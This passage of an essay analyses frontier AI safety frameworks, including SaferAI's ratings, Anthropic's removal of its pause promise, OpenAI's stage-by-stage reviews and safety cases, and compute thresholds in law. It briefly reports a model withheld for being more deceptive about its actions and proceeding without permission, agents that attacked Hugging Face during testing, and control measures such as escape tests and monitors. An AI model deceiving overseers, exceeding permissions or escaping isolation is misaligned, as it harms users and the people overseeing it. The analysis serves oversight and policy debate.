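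Under this method, a company gains from every added commitment, even if the company is far behind the others. But the ranking depends on the weights. Meta scored 21 percent overall and Google DeepMind 20 percent. In the four groups, Meta scored 23, 27, 20 and 15, and Google DeepMind scored 22, 21, 27 and 12. If the third group, risk treatment, counted double, Google DeepMind would lead Meta by 21.8 percent to 21. Another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta only 5. SaferAI explains that it considers only explicit commitments in the frameworks, while other ratings also consider factors such as safety research and reports on individual models.

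The totals also don't imply any particular action. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8, but a regulator couldn't infer from these numbers whether either company should be allowed to release its next model.

Scores on single criteria are more informative, and weaken the claim that outsiders can check gates. Meta scored highest of the twelve companies on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, with 22 percent. OpenAI scored 16 percent, xAI 13, and the rest below 10. No company expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI, for example, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but doesn't say what chance of such harm it would accept. Eight companies scored 10 percent or less on numerical capability thresholds. No company set a numerical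 standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

Companies were clearer about how they decide whether to go ahead than about stopping. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 percent for explaining how they make that decision. For commitments to halt development if safeguards prove inadequate, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI each scored 50 percent, and the other eight scored 25 percent or less.

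SaferAI acknowledges that it checked whether commitments exist, not whether they are adequate. A company could score well even if its thresholds were too high to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. It concedes that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Google similarly defends its own framework by saying that its assessments will often be partly subjective because the science is still developing. This is a good reason not to give exact probabilities, but a weaker reason to give no limit at all.

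### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so the company's leading score doesn't reflect version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on February 24, 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched each capability level with the safety and security measures needed to keep risk acceptable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the old policy's commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if they outgrew Anthropic's ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. Version 3.0 no longer contains this promise.

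That change left the threshold where it was, but the same test result can now lead to a different action. According to Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, Anthropic now pauses only if its leadership decides that two conditions hold at once. Semafor reported in February that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's main reason, as Mentat quotes it, is that a pause by one developer while others carried on "could result in a world that is less safe". The company also reviewed the earlier versions of its policy. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the review found that the policy had led to somewhat stronger safeguards, encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, and influenced the laws in California and New York. But it hadn't produced agreement about how dangerous particular models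 were, especially in biology, and governments had acted slowly.

The disagreement over biology is evidence against one of the main arguments for gates. Anthropic had described its capability levels in advance, and people still disagreed about the danger after seeing the results. A more precise threshold might have prevented some of that disagreement, but only if people had also agreed on how the test results related to actual harm.

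Anthropic's old promise was also less firm than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions said that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The writer admits that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself. A gate that the company can rewrite restrains it mainly through the risk of embarrassment and lost trust, which may still be worth something. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has replaced its hard commitments with arguments that need only seem reasonable to Anthropic.

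A public roadmap of dated safety goals is part of what replaced them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports on one such goal, which was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding them. The deadline was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic judged that it had met the goal on October 6, 2026. A dated goal is a gate on the company's own work. It can improve safeguards before a model needs them, but it sets no rule for what happens if a dangerous model arrives before Anthropic meets the goal.

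Some of the thresholds had also changed by August 2026, as Anthropic's risk report shows. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short Swedish article, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy by November. If the report is correct, the policy still contains at least one provision that takes effect only in certain circumstances.

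Anthropic has since delayed its work, although no rule forced it to. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company postponed initial training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an essay that no safety or security incident prompted the decision and that the company had raised the standards it must meet before training. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, says the same essay announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Both accounts may be accurate, since a company can delay training and release at the same time.

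Dropping the promise therefore didn't stop Anthropic from slowing down. But outsiders couldn't have predicted the delay from a threshold, and they have no published result to check before training resumes. Anthropic also made the decision after its main rival, OpenAI, had paused training of its most capable models in September and cancelled a release. thezvi argued at the time, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, that Anthropic's position was strong enough for it to wait. A voluntary delay under those conditions is weak evidence of what the company would do if it were behind.

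### OpenAI adds a review before each stage

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework. The reason it gave, according to Free Press Journal, was that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dated from 2023. OpenAI also said it was tightening its standards more widely, not only responding to the Hugging Face attack. The changes it has described so far mostly make its requirements stricter, though the timing invites suspicion because a gate matters most when a model reaches it.

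OpenAI does not appear to have published a finished replacement by the end of November. Help Net Security still cited the 2025 version in late October. OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

OpenAI reached a stricter verdict on Astra by applying its existing Critical threshold to new test results. It then changed how it handles its leading models generally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI trains its leading models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their isolation. It also monitors all internal use that involves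 tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity.

These reviews are also gates, but they depend on the stage a model is about to enter as well as on its abilities. A model with the same abilities may need different protection when it enters training, when employees begin to use it, and when customers get access. Reviewing each stage partly fixes a weakness in OpenAI's High tier, since a gate on release could not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face during testing.

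OpenAI eventually wants a safety case, like those Google requires at its Critical Capability Levels, before it continues training a leading model. In it, the developer might claim that a model cannot escape from its test environment, that monitors would notice an attempt, and that staff could stop it in time. Reviewers then examine the evidence for each claim. Unlike a capability score, a safety case can account for safeguards and for how claims depend on one another. For instance, reviewers shouldn't count the test environment and the monitors as separate protections if the same fault could disable both.

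A safety case can also contain gates. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested and to set specific levels of such recognition that would block further progress. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model receives rewards for successful behaviour, and not to later use inside or outside the company.

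The drawback of a safety case is that the company writes the argument and its own staff review it. Two developers could also present equally convincing cases for very different amounts of risk. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Outside assessors may help. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal models and systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests.

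OpenAI's decision in September to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that a developer can act on a score even without a gate. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was more deceptive about what it had done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission. These tests measured behaviour rather than dangerous ability, and the comparison with an earlier model seems to have mattered more than any capability tier. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. The company therefore had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to withhold the model, and a low safety score might have less effect on a model that customers wanted.

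### When rivals' safeguards count

A company can change how much risk it accepts without changing its threshold or its list of safeguards. When Google compares a model that has reached a level for misuse with other public models, it may consider their safeguards as well as their abilities. Google reasons that if similarly capable models have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. It may also judge that a model's weights are adequately protected because their protection matches that of comparable models.

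According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a related OpenAI provision lets it adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided the change doesn't raise the overall level of risk. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy also allowed the company to lower its required safeguards in such circumstances.

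These provisions can be harmful when every company follows them, even if they are reasonable for a single company. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 percent unless all five models have strong safeguards, in which case it is 0.1 percent. If only one company adds them, the chance stays at 1 percent, so each company can truthfully say that its own model makes almost no difference. If they all act on that reasoning, the risk stays ten times as high as it needs to be.

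Google recognises this problem and says that its safeguards will reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. In the proposal for shared limits described earlier, OpenAI argues that common standards would let companies take precautions without losing ground to competitors. InfoCom reports that OpenAI cites its own September pause as a costly decision that it had to make without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. But the proposal does not specify what role governments would have.

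### What the law requires

The main laws mostly require companies to set and explain their own level of capability at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. None of these laws sets that level itself.

| Rules | Must a developer use gates? | May it use scores? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for four named kinds of risk | Yes, to define the tiers or to add other evidence |
| California's SB 53 | It must explain its thresholds, but chooses their form and level | Yes, the law leaves this open |
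| New York's RAISE Act | Largely as in California | Yes, the law leaves this open |

The European Code is the most specific. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, it calls for measurable tiers defined by capability. Developers may add a model's behavioural tendencies or estimates of risk. For other risks, they may use different acceptance criteria if tiers are unsuitable. A developer that signs the Code also agrees to go ahead with a model only if it has determined the risks are acceptable. The Code therefore requires a gate on the final decision but lets the developer propose where to set it. Signing is voluntary but offers a way to show compliance with the EU's binding AI Act.

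California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. According to SaferAI, the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. If a company promises to withhold any model scoring above 60, it plainly breaks that promise by releasing one that scores 65. It is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise to take "appropriate" measures. The law partly compensates for this by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

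In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill would have set a gate based on risk instead of ability, and courts would have decided what was unreasonable. Later amendments made the act less strict and brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Companies can also put their legal duties and their wider promises in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the Californian and European rules, applies to models released to the public and, in some cases, to models used internally that might get round human oversight. Anthropic has a compliance framework too. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi repeats a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that this framework is weaker than Anthropic's main policy and has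 no binding provisions on internal use. If regulators enforce only the compliance document, a company can make ambitious promises elsewhere with less legal risk.

But vague wording won't protect a company from every lawsuit. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating state unfair competition law. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also calls its safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. The nuisance claim concerns danger to the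 public, so it could succeed even if OpenAI had followed every threshold in its framework. The deception claim could make companies more cautious about promising anything.

Amodei has proposed giving regulators a stronger gate. Mathur reports that companies would have to assess the risks before training or internal use, and that government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if they found the risks unacceptable. This would take the final decision away from the company that profits from a favourable result. But regulators would still need to define "unacceptable" and have enough expertise to challenge the developer's evidence.

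### Training computation as a gate

Some laws use a numerical gate on training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Californian and New York laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and impose most duties only on large companies.

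A developer can estimate the figure before training starts. For a common type of language model, a rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, which is just below the European threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is just above. No test of dangerous ability could give an answer this early, and poor elicitation can't lower the operation count.

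But computation is a poor measure of danger. A small model trained on virology may be more useful for making a weapon than a much larger general one. Developers also learn to produce the same ability with less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, an ability that required 4 × 10²⁵ operations would require only 5 × 10²⁴ after three years, and a new model with that ability would fall below the European threshold. Even an accurate count of training computation would leave out improvements from better tools or from more computation when somebody uses the model.

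A compute threshold is therefore better for deciding which developers must test and report than for deciding which models they may release. Setting it too low subjects some harmless models to extra tests, while setting it too high may exempt a dangerous model from the duties. Regulators therefore need to revise the threshold as training methods improve, as the European Commission has the power to do under the AI Act.
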